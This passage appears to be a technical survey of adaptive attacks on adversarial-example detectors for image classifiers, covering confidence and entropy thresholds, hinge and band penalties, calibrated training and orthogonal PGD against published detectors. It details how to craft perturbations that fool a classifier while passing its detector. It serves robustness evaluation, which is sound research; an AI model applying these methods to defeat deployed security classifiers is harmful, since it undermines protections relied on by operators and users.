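The entropy H of the predicted probabilities p is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely, so the detector accepts an image if H is below a limit h. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of p from the uniform distribution, which equals log K − H, and its results were highly correlated with those of the highest probability. Entropy and the highest probability can still differ in which images they accept. If the top class of ten has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other class has all the remaining probability and 1.55 when the other nine share it equally.

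A third option is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. *Igeood* (2022) notes that unscaled softmax outputs are usually "spiky", with nearly all the probability on one class, which makes unusual images harder to detect. Changing T can change which of two images gets the higher score. Suppose one image has the logits 20, 17 and eight zeros, and another has 6 and nine zeros. At T = 1 their scores are 0.95 and 0.98, but at T = 10 they are 0.35 and 0.17.

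### False alarms and low-confidence examples

A higher threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more clean images. Defenders therefore usually choose the false alarm rate first and derive τ from it, using only clean images that the network classifies correctly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) sets τ so that 99% of these images pass. It avoids the usual summary over all thresholds because that summary includes performance at thresholds that reject an unacceptable share of clean images.

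An attack that looks for the smallest change to an image stops just after the target's logit overtakes the others. At that point the target is nearly tied with another class, so its probability is at most about 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use the term "low-confidence adversarial examples" for those produced by the margin loss with κ = 0. A detector that rejects any image whose highest class probability is below 0.9 rejects practically all of them.

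The low confidence occurs because the attack stops at the decision boundary, and an attack that continues past it can produce high-confidence examples. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang et al., 2021) ran ten steps of PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which lowered its accuracy to 0.22%. With a confidence threshold that kept at least 95% of the correctly classified images, accuracy on the accepted images was 0.18%. On an adversarially trained network, the same kind of threshold raised accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23%. The attack was not designed to evade a detector.

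### A hinge on the target's probability

An attacker who knows the threshold can add a penalty that is zero once the image passes. The obvious choice is max(τ − p_t, 0), but like output l1 it has almost no gradient while the target is unlikely. A better version uses the target's lead over all the other classes combined:

$$m=z_t-\log\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j},\qquad R_{hinge}=\max\Big(\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-m,\;0\Big).$$

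The ratio p_t/(1 − p_t) equals e^m, so this penalty reaches zero exactly when p_t reaches τ. Until then, its gradient is −1 for the target class and p_j/(1 − p_t) for each other class j. The non-target entries sum to 1, so the gradient stays strong up to the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner also built their losses against detectors from logits. These losses have gradients of roughly constant size, so a single weight c can work throughout the attack.

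The hinge should use the target's probability, p_t, although the detector uses the highest probability of any class, max pᵢ. The original image usually passes the detector because the network is confident in its true class, so a penalty on max pᵢ starts at zero. When the attack has lowered the true class to 0.6 and raised the target to 0.4, this penalty becomes active and pushes the true class back up. If the penalty uses p_t instead and τ is above 0.5, it reaches zero only if the image has the target label and passes the detector.

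### An entropy term

For a detector that limits entropy to h, the corresponding penalty is

$$R_H=\max\big(H(p)-h,\;0\big),\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}=-p_j\,(\log p_j+H).$$

A descent step on the entropy H raises the logit of every class with a probability above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. Like a penalty on the highest probability, the entropy term doesn't distinguish the target from any other class. At probabilities of 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the target, e^(−H) is 0.51, so the step strengthens the true class. At 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, it raises the two leading logits and lowers the third. The attacker should therefore add the entropy term only after the target has taken the lead.

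Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, suggest entropy as a differentiable substitute for the highest class probability. They use it in a defence that searches for a confident prediction near an uncertain image. This works because the defender doesn't mind which class the model becomes confident in, whereas a targeted attacker needs it to be the target class.

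An attacker can also do without the entropy term, because a high enough probability for the target limits the entropy. When p_t is at least τ, and τ is at least 1/K, the entropy is at most

$$-\tau\log\tau-(1-\tau)\log(1-\tau)+(1-\tau)\log(K-1).$$

For τ = 0.9, the expression equals 0.54 with 10 classes and 1.02 with 1,000. The attacker can choose the τ that makes it equal h and then use the hinge on p_t.

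### A band for suspiciously high confidence

Pushing the target as far ahead as possible gets an image past a minimum threshold, but a detector may also flag scores higher than those of any clean image. The attacker then has to keep the score within a range. If clean images have leads m between a and b, a suitable penalty is

$$R_{band}=\max(a-m,0)+\max(m-b,0).$$

Applying the band to the lead works better than applying it to the probability, because softmax maps large leads to nearly identical probabilities. For example, leads of 11.5 and 16.1 correspond to probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.9999999.

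The band's upper limit is often unnecessary. When the loss is a weighted sum with an input distance, the margin loss stops increasing the lead once it reaches κ, and the distance term moves the image back toward the original if the lead goes higher. Under a fixed budget, no term corrects an excessive lead, but the attacker can save every intermediate image and pick one whose lead is in the range.

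An attack can also keep the confidence score within the clean range by matching the internal features of a real image of the target class. If an altered image has almost the same features as a clean image, it also has almost the same logits, and so almost the same confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors.

*Calibration Attacks* describes attacks that make a network underconfident, overconfident or randomly confident without changing its predicted labels, and reports that they need few queries. Such attacks can undermine a detector that relies on confidence scores even when the classifier's accuracy is unchanged. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, an attack on an EfficientNet image classifier left about 20% of its most confident predictions wrong.

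### Output losses that already ensure confidence

Several output losses guarantee a high score by themselves if the attack drives them low enough. These are the values at which each one ensures that the target's probability is at least 0.9:

| Loss | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Output l1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output l2 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| Margin | −4.4 | −9.1 |
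| Logit | none | none |
| Targeted DLR | none | none |

Cross-entropy and output l1 depend only on p_t, so their values show whether the image passes the detector. The logit loss ignores the other classes, so no value of it guarantees a particular probability. Rescaling the logits changes the confidence but not the DLR loss, so the DLR loss doesn't determine the confidence either.

Cross-entropy is convenient here, but its gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises, so in a weighted sum the attacker needs a larger c to reach a stricter threshold. With the margin loss, the attacker only has to choose κ correctly.

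### The kappa that guarantees acceptance

With a lead of κ over every other logit, the target's probability is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)). Requiring this minimum to be at least τ and solving for κ gives

$$\kappa\ge\ln\frac{(K-1)\,\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The bound covers the worst case, in which all the other classes are equally likely. If a single rival has all the remaining probability, a lead of ln(τ/(1−τ)) is enough. The lead that an attack needs lies between the two:

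| Threshold τ | One rival | All rivals equal, 10 classes | All rivals equal, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 |

An attack that reaches the guaranteed margin needs no detector penalty, so the attacker doesn't have to balance a third term against the other two. But this margin can be larger than the detector requires, especially with 1,000 classes, where the worst case it covers is unlikely. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change should use the hinge instead, or lower κ step by step while checking the actual probability.

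The extra lead can require a larger change to the image. Suppose the target starts 6 behind the leading class of ten, and the gap closes at a steady rate as the change grows. Reaching a lead of 4.4 then takes 73% more change than reaching a tie. With 1,000 classes and a lead of 9.1, the attack needs about two and a half times as much change as a tie does. If the network's logits are a hundred times larger, so that the target starts 600 behind, the lead of 4.4 adds less than 1% to the change. A fixed confidence threshold therefore gives very little protection to a network that is extremely confident on every input.

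If the detector divides the logits by a temperature T, the lead shrinks to κ/T, so the attacker has to multiply the bound by T. At T = 10 and τ = 0.9, the bound is 44 for 10 classes and 91 for 1,000. A high temperature also lowers the scores of clean images, so the defender has to lower τ to let them through, and the detector does not necessarily become much stronger. Consider a clean image whose top logit leads nine equal rivals by 10. Its score is 0.9996 at T = 1 and 0.23 at T = 10. If the defender sets the threshold at this score, the bound gives κ = 10 in both cases.

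### Rejection with an adversarially trained network

Since an attacker can always ask for more confidence, a defender has to make high confidence in a wrong class hard to reach within the distance budget. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training already does this to some extent. If a wrong class has a probability of at least q, the true class has at most 1 − q, so the cross-entropy for the true class is at least −log(1 − q). Let ρ be the average of the highest cross-entropy that an attacker can cause on each image. By Markov's inequality, the share of images on which the attacker can reach a wrong-class probability of q is at most

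$$\frac{\rho}{-\log(1-q)}.$$

For ρ = 0.5, the bound is 72% for q = 0.5, 22% for q = 0.9 and 11% for q = 0.99. The bound on confident errors is therefore lower than the bound on errors in general. However, the argument needs the true value of ρ on new images, and training only lowers an estimate of ρ based on a limited set of images and an imperfect attack.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity changes of about 0.03. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, they ran PGD towards every wrong class, with 100 steps and 10 random starts, and kept the result with the highest confidence. The attack was adapted to the detector in that it aimed for high confidence as well as a wrong label.

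| Budget | Threshold | Attack success without detector | With detector | Correctly classified clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

At a budget of 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 stopped four fifths of the successful attacks. At 0.03, the budget used in training, it stopped only one in seven and rejected one clean image in ten. The stricter threshold stopped more attacks but rejected almost a quarter of the clean images. On an ordinary network, the detector barely helped even at the smallest budget, where a threshold of 0.99 lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

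Some of these success rates are probably too low. Wu and colleagues themselves cite an accuracy of 45.8% for this network under a strong attack. The network classifies about 87% of clean images correctly, so that attack must have fooled it on nearly half of those images, compared with 34.7% here.

The same paper also shows how much the search matters. An adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack, with a budget of 0.03, found wrong predictions with at least 0.9 confidence for 26 of 300 images. The paper inferred from this, with 90% confidence, that such predictions exist for at most 19% of images. However, its PGD attack found them for 29.7% of the correctly classified images, which contradicts the inference.

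Wu and colleagues concluded that confidence "loses control" near the 0.03 boundary. They suggested training the model to predict correctly only within a smaller neighbourhood of each image and to have low confidence outside it.

### Confidence-calibrated training

Stutz and colleagues developed a training method along these lines. Standard adversarial training asks for full confidence in the true class everywhere within the budget ε. Theirs asks for less confidence as the change δ grows. The target vector for an attacked image is

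$$\tilde y=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\mathbf 1,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

where e_y is the vector with 1 at the true class, **1** is a vector of ones, and ρ = 10 is an exponent unrelated to the ρ in Wu and colleagues' bound. With 10 classes, the true class's target probability is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 for a change of a tenth of the budget, and almost exactly 0.1 for half the budget. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, so the network still learns to classify those confidently.

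The aim is for low confidence to extend beyond the changes seen in training. If a network is already uncertain at the edge of the perturbation budget, it may stay uncertain further out. Training it for high confidence up to the edge does nothing to make it uncertain just outside the budget.

Untargeted cross-entropy would be a poor loss for attacking such a network, because it lowers the true class's probability without concentrating the remaining probability on any one wrong class. Stutz and colleagues instead maximised the highest probability among the wrong classes, in both training and testing. They accepted a PGD step only if it improved this objective and otherwise reduced the step size. They used seven kinds of attack and counted the most confident result for each image.

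The baseline for comparison was adversarial training that also used half clean images, and both networks had a threshold that kept 99% of correctly classified clean images. The table gives the error rate among images that the attacker could get past the threshold. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Budget | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
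|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| l1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |

The calibrated networks appear to resist l2 and l1 attacks much better, although their training included neither. They also made fewer errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10, their clean error with the threshold in place was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training.

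But the l2 results can't be right. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 0.03 gives an l2 distance of 1.66, so the l2 budget of 2 includes every image that the first l-infinity budget allows. The worst-case error in the l2 row should therefore be at least about as high as in the first row. On the calibrated networks it is 10 percentage points lower for SVHN and 16 lower for CIFAR-10, so the l2 attacks must have missed many adversarial examples that the l-infinity attacks found.

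Differences between runs also suggested that the networks were hard to search. On SVHN, the best single run against the calibrated network gave an error of 23.6%, and combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the best run gave 52.1% and the combination 56.0%. When separate runs keep finding different failures, further runs or a better attack are likely to find more. Stutz and colleagues take these results as evidence that their calibrated network is harder to attack, but the results show this only for the attacks they used.

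### The re-evaluation

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested calibrated training with a stronger set of attacks. In the next table, a test image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if the attack finds a version within the l-infinity budget that gets a wrong label and passes the detector. Both networks use a confidence threshold.

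| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | Calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% |

Calibrated training lost its advantage on SVHN but kept a large one on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, which exceeds the changes used in training. Chen and colleagues attribute its weaker results to their better attacks. Their figures aren't fully comparable with the originals, because they also include rejected clean images, and the thresholds for SVHN and CIFAR-10 reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. On MNIST, the budget and false-alarm rate didn't change, but the figure at a budget of 0.3 still rose from 7.4% to 16.8%. The calibrated MNIST network rejected 1.82% of clean test images, so counting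 those rejections explains less than two percentage points of the increase.

The same evaluation included a method by Pang and colleagues that multiplies the confidence by a second, learned factor. The product is meant to estimate the probability of the true label, which the detector doesn't have access to. With the actual probability, a threshold of one half would reject every wrong prediction, because the true label has less than half the probability whenever another class is more probable. On the adversarially trained network that had reached 57.23% with a confidence threshold, rejecting by the true label's probability would have given 88.75%. The learned estimate fell far short of that. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had a failure rate of 51.2%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold.

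### Forcing the detector to reject

All these results treat the rejection of an attacked image as a success for the defender. Rejection may also serve the attacker, for example if a driving system that rejects a traffic sign has to hand control to a person. The loss for this attack is simple because it has no target class and only has to lower the highest probability.

Chen and colleagues therefore also counted a rejection as a failure if the attack changed the image by no more than a twentieth of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the failure rate of calibrated training rose from 72.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 100% on SVHN. For adversarial training with a threshold, it rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. The results differ because calibrated training teaches the network to become less confident as soon as an attack changes the image. At a twentieth of the budget, the target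 probability for the true class is already down to 0.64.

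## Combining the classifier loss with a detector penalty

A large lead for the target is not enough to get past detectors that apply a separate test, often with a second neural network. The usual attack on such a system minimises a weighted sum of the output loss L and a detector penalty R:

$$\text{minimise}\quad L(x',t)+\lambda\,R(x')\quad\text{with}\quad D(x,x')\le\varepsilon .$$

The attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs t and the detector accepts the image, and a low sum doesn't guarantee both. Suppose L is the margin loss without a floor, the detector accepts images with R below zero, and λ is 1. An image with L = 1 and R = −5 has a sum of −4, but the classifier doesn't output t. An image with L = −1 and R = −1 succeeds but has a higher sum, −2, so minimizing the sum favors the first image.

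*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses its distance budget to lower a score that was already low enough. Replacing the terms with max(L, 0) and max(R, 0) removes the incentive, since neither term can fall below zero. However, the two gradients can still conflict until both conditions hold.

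### Why a single weight can fail

With a fixed distance budget, the attacker doesn't have to weigh the output loss against the distance, because it is easy to move an image back inside the budget. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that it is harder to move an image back into the set that a detector accepts, because that set is complicated and no simple formula gives the nearest image in it. The weighted sum therefore brings back a constant to tune, which has to suit both the start and the end of the search.

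Choosing the penalty weight λ is difficult if the size of the detector's gradient changes a lot. Suppose the detector turns a score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of this function is 0.25 at s = 0 and about 0.000045 at s = 10. A λ large enough to have an effect at s = 10 would make the penalty's gradient about 5,500 times larger near the threshold at s = 0, where it would overwhelm the output loss. Using s itself as the penalty avoids this problem, which is also why the margin loss uses logits.

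The two gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues measured this in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) for a detector that reconstructs a network's intermediate values from its last layer and looks for large errors. On 1,000 successful adversarial examples, the gradient for misclassification and the gradient for lowering the detector's score had a median cosine of −0.762 and conflicted 99.8% of the time. These measurements come from the end of an attack that ignored the detector, so the conflict may be milder at the start.

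Some detectors have no useful gradient, for example because they round values or count steps. Their scores are flat almost everywhere, so a larger λ only multiplies a zero gradient. The attacker can replace the component responsible with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only for components that are already almost differentiable.

### An example with two directions

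Suppose the output loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the detector penalty in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is −0.8. For a small step, the improvement in each term is proportional to the dot product of the step with that term's direction:

| Step | Direction | Improvement in output loss | Improvement in detector penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | −0.3 |
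| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Classifier step, projected | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Detector step, projected | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 |

Both terms improve only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the detector's gradient becomes ten times shorter during the search, the range becomes 8 to 12.5, and a λ of 1 no longer improves both terms. In general, if the cosine is −s, the range runs from s to 1/s, with both ends multiplied by the ratio of the classifier's gradient length to the detector's. With Yun and colleagues' median cosine and gradients of equal length, the range would be 0.76 to 1.31.

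The projected steps are also weighted sums. The direction (0.36, 0.48) is the step for λ = 0.8, and (0, 0.6) is parallel to the step for λ = 1.25. Projection therefore sets λ to one end of the useful range and recalculates it at every step.

### Searching, stopping and projecting

The simplest remedy is to try several values of λ. The attacker lowers λ if the classifier doesn't assign the target label, and raises it if the detector rejects the result. Each value needs a new run, and the best one can differ between images. If an attack fails in both ways, the attacker can't tell from the result whether to raise or lower λ.

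Bryniarski and colleagues avoid λ with a selective attack, which follows the gradient of L when the classifier's output is not t and the gradient of R when it is. In the example, one step of each kind adds up to (0.2, 0.6), the same as a single step with λ = 1. The attack takes more steps on whichever term needs them, so it effectively adjusts the weight as it goes. But when the gradients conflict, each step undoes much of the one before.

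Their orthogonal attack reduces this by removing the part of each step that affects the other term. When the label is still wrong, it uses

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla R}{\lVert\nabla R\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla R ,$$

and once the label is right, it uses the same expression with L and R exchanged. In the example, one step of each kind then improves both terms by 0.36 instead of 0.2. (The formula in the paper projects onto the wrong gradient if its notation has the usual meaning. The result would be a longer or shorter step along ∇L, which isn't orthogonal to ∇R.)

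Projection can reduce progress on both losses when their gradients don't conflict. If the detector's direction were (0.8, 0.6), a plain classifier step would improve the output loss by 1 and the detector penalty by 0.8, while the projected step would improve them by 0.36 and 0. An attacker could avoid this by projecting only when the gradients conflict. Taking the sign of a projected step can also worsen the detector penalty. The signs of the earlier projected step, (0.36, 0.48), are (1, 1), and a step in that direction worsens the penalty by 0.2. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, the projected step is zero.

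### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four published detectors, with a random target for each image. The honeypot defence plants a pattern in the network during training and checks for traces of it. Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's internal values. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that uses a transformed version of the image. SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first three experiments used CIFAR-10 and the SPAM experiment used ImageNet.

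The table gives the share of images that were classified as the target class and passed the detector, with the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. The budgets are l-infinity distances.

| Detector | In the defence's own tests | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.031 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
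| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

Neither attack is always better. At a budget of 0.01, the selective attack was more than twice as successful on DLA as the orthogonal attack. This may be because DLA's gradients and the classifier's often point in similar directions, in which case projection discards useful progress. With a threshold that rejects half of all clean images, the orthogonal attack did much better on the honeypot defence (93% vs. 50.5%) and on SID (76.6% vs. 49.1%).

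To attack SPAM, Bryniarski and colleagues used a smooth approximation of its pixel statistics and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network trained on them. Their result is therefore better evidence against the statistics than against the complete original detector.

These experiments do not show how much the new steps improve on a weighted sum with a well-chosen λ. The defences' own tests used different attacks, so the large gains over those results could have several causes. One researcher tried both methods on the honeypot defence.

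### The honeypot defence

The honeypot defence rejects an image if its internal values have too high a cosine similarity to the average values produced by images that contain the planted pattern. In the original evaluation, the reported detection AUC was at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against the strongest adaptive attacks in that evaluation, which could make changes 6.3 times as large, the reported AUC was 0.76.

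Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, minimised a weighted sum of untargeted cross-entropy and the cosine similarity. With 100 gradient steps and the original budget of 8/255, this lowered the AUC to 0.46. The defence's developers had tried an objective of the same form without success, and Carlini could not explain why. One possible explanation is a poor choice of λ, because the useful range was narrow. Tuning it by hand, he found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

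He then alternated between the two terms and projected the classifier steps, which lowered the AUC to 0.02. At a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones. Most of the damage had come from the weighted sum, though, which had already lowered the AUC from at least 0.76 to the level of guessing, with much smaller changes than the defence's paper had allowed.

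An AUC of 0.02 also means the attack lowered the detector scores more than it had to. Nearly every adversarial image scored as more normal than a typical clean one, so a defender could catch many of them by rejecting unusually low scores as well as high ones. The attacker would then have to aim for a typical score instead of the lowest one.

In response, the defence's developers added randomness and more layers. Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked a version that compares only a random sample of the internal values, and the table above shows the results.

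### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

The need to choose the objective carefully was already clear in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. They adapted the loss of their l2 attack to each detector. Here are the mean l2 distances for six of the methods:

| What the detector uses | Loss in the attack | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | Margin on the retrained network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
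| A separate network | Margin with a detector class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A network attached to an inner layer | Margin with a detector class | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to the features of clean images | Margin plus a hinge | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Changes in the output when parts of the network are switched off | Average margin over random versions of the network | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
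| A blurred copy of the image | Margin on the blurred image | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |

Against separate detection networks, they turned the detector into an additional class of the classifier. If s is the detector's logit, which is positive when it rejects the image, the logits of the combined system are

$$G_i=z_i\quad\text{for } i\le K,\qquad G_{K+1}=(s+1)\max_j z_j .$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit exactly when the detector rejects. The ordinary margin loss on G therefore covers both conditions and needs no λ. For example, suppose the logits are (3, 8, 0), the second class is the target and s is 0.5. The extra logit is then 12, so the margin loss is 4 even though the classifier already outputs the target. This form is also mostly linear, so its gradient stays about the same size.

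The same construction failed against the detector that uses dropout (switching off random parts of the network) and measures how much the output varies. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to its measuring variation in the softmax probabilities, whose gradients differ too much in size. They dropped the detector term and minimised the average margin loss over several random versions of the network. If all of these versions output the target, the variation is small even without the detector term. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

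The attack on the detector that compares features with those of clean images had two stages. The first stage found an ordinary adversarial example. The second started from that example and added a hinge penalty on the detector's score to the loss. The penalty became zero once the detector scored the image as more typical than half of the training images. Splitting the search allowed a different constant c in each stage.

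Several of the remaining methods failed even without an attack designed to evade them. One seemed to work on MNIST because ordinary attacks change pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always black in real digits. It did not separate adversarial images from clean ones on CIFAR-10. Another, which applied a series of tests to the network's inner layers, rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

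### A loss with four terms

Hu and colleagues proposed a detector in 2019 that is difficult to express as a penalty. It accepts an image only if random noise hardly changes the classifier's output and a few gradient steps are enough to change the predicted label. Ordinary clean images meet both conditions. An adversarial example near a decision boundary tends to fail the noise test, and one that the classifier labels with very high confidence tends to need too many steps.

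Their own adaptive attack minimised λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄. The first term is cross-entropy, and the second measures how much noise changes the output. The other two are lower for images whose label would change after one more gradient step, either towards another class or away from the current one. These two terms aren't differentiable, so the attack used approximate gradients for them.

Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any optimiser could minimise all four terms at once. Since L₂, L₃ and L₄ had no weights of their own, they suspected that cross-entropy would dominate the result. They also found that the attack's version of PGD used raw gradients instead of their signs, which probably explains why it succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy but 32% with the margin loss.

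Their replacement has no detector term. It first makes a high-confidence adversarial example x′ with 100 steps of PGD, then searches the line between the original image and x′:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x .$$

An image near x′ resists noise but lies too far from the decision boundary, while an image close to the boundary is easy to move across it but fails the noise test. A point between the two often passes both tests. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α was slow and sometimes missed such a point, because α could be below 0.0001, so the attack used a binary search. The search as written in the paper moves α in the wrong direction at each step, probably by mistake. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

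They prefer simple attacks because their failures are easier to diagnose. When an attack with four terms fails, the cause could be any of the terms, their weights, the approximate gradients or a bug.

Matching logits also makes a detector term unnecessary. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a related detector that checks how noise changes the differences between logits, and claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues made the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none.

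### What detectors can still do

All these attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. This is reasonable for measuring robustness, but a real attacker may know less. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in use but has to train a substitute on different data. Against the detector with an extra class for adversarial images, 98% of these attacks succeeded on MNIST, at a mean distance of 5.3. The same kind of transfer attack had needed a mean distance of 5.1 without the detector. Most of the extra difficulty came from not having the classifier, and keeping the detector secret added little.

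A detector can also be useful without stopping every attack. The dropout detector raised the mean distance on CIFAR-10 to 1.1, about five times the original value. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the changes to the images were still invisible. An attacker with a strict distance limit would probably fail on many more images than without the detector.

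Some detectors make the attacker's search harder. Attackers who can only submit images and see the output may need thousands of similar queries, and a detector can look for that pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that two standard query attacks never succeeded against its detector on ImageNet. Against an older detector, they succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, with about 23,000 and 41,000 queries on average. An adaptive attack did succeed against the new detector, but only with substantial noise. Such detectors don't protect against an attacker who has the model and can run the search offline.

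Training the detector on attacks against itself seems to help more than using a fixed test. *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, a defence from 2020, uses one adversarially trained detector for each class. The paper's own attack raised the detector scores of all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues fixed that class as the target, minimised the margin loss until the target had a small lead, and then raised only the target's detector score.

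At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the attack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, which classifies with the detectors themselves, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. However, ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37% without a detector.

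### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

No recent detector seems to have clearly withstood attacks by someone who knows how it works, but two have stopped a substantial share of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a copy of the classifier on images that fool the original and also challenge the copy. This "verifier" then rejects an image if it gives too little probability to the class that the original predicts. They compared it with four older kinds of detector and attacked each through its own score. The table gives the share of successful targeted examples that the detector accepted, at a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean images:

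| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance to the features of clean images | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| A simple classifier on internal values | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, l2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

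All rows except the last are for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Two other l-infinity attacks on the verifier gave nearly the same results, but they also optimised against its score, so a different objective might still work better. In a test on CIFAR-10, leaving out the training against adaptive attacks raised the acceptance rate from 53.8% to 99.8%.

The l2 attack had a budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, this allows every perturbation within the l-infinity budget, because those have an l2 norm of at most 1.74. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the l-infinity budget allows l2 norms up to 5.2. The l2 budget is therefore relatively tighter on STL-10, which may explain why the verifier appeared so much stronger there.

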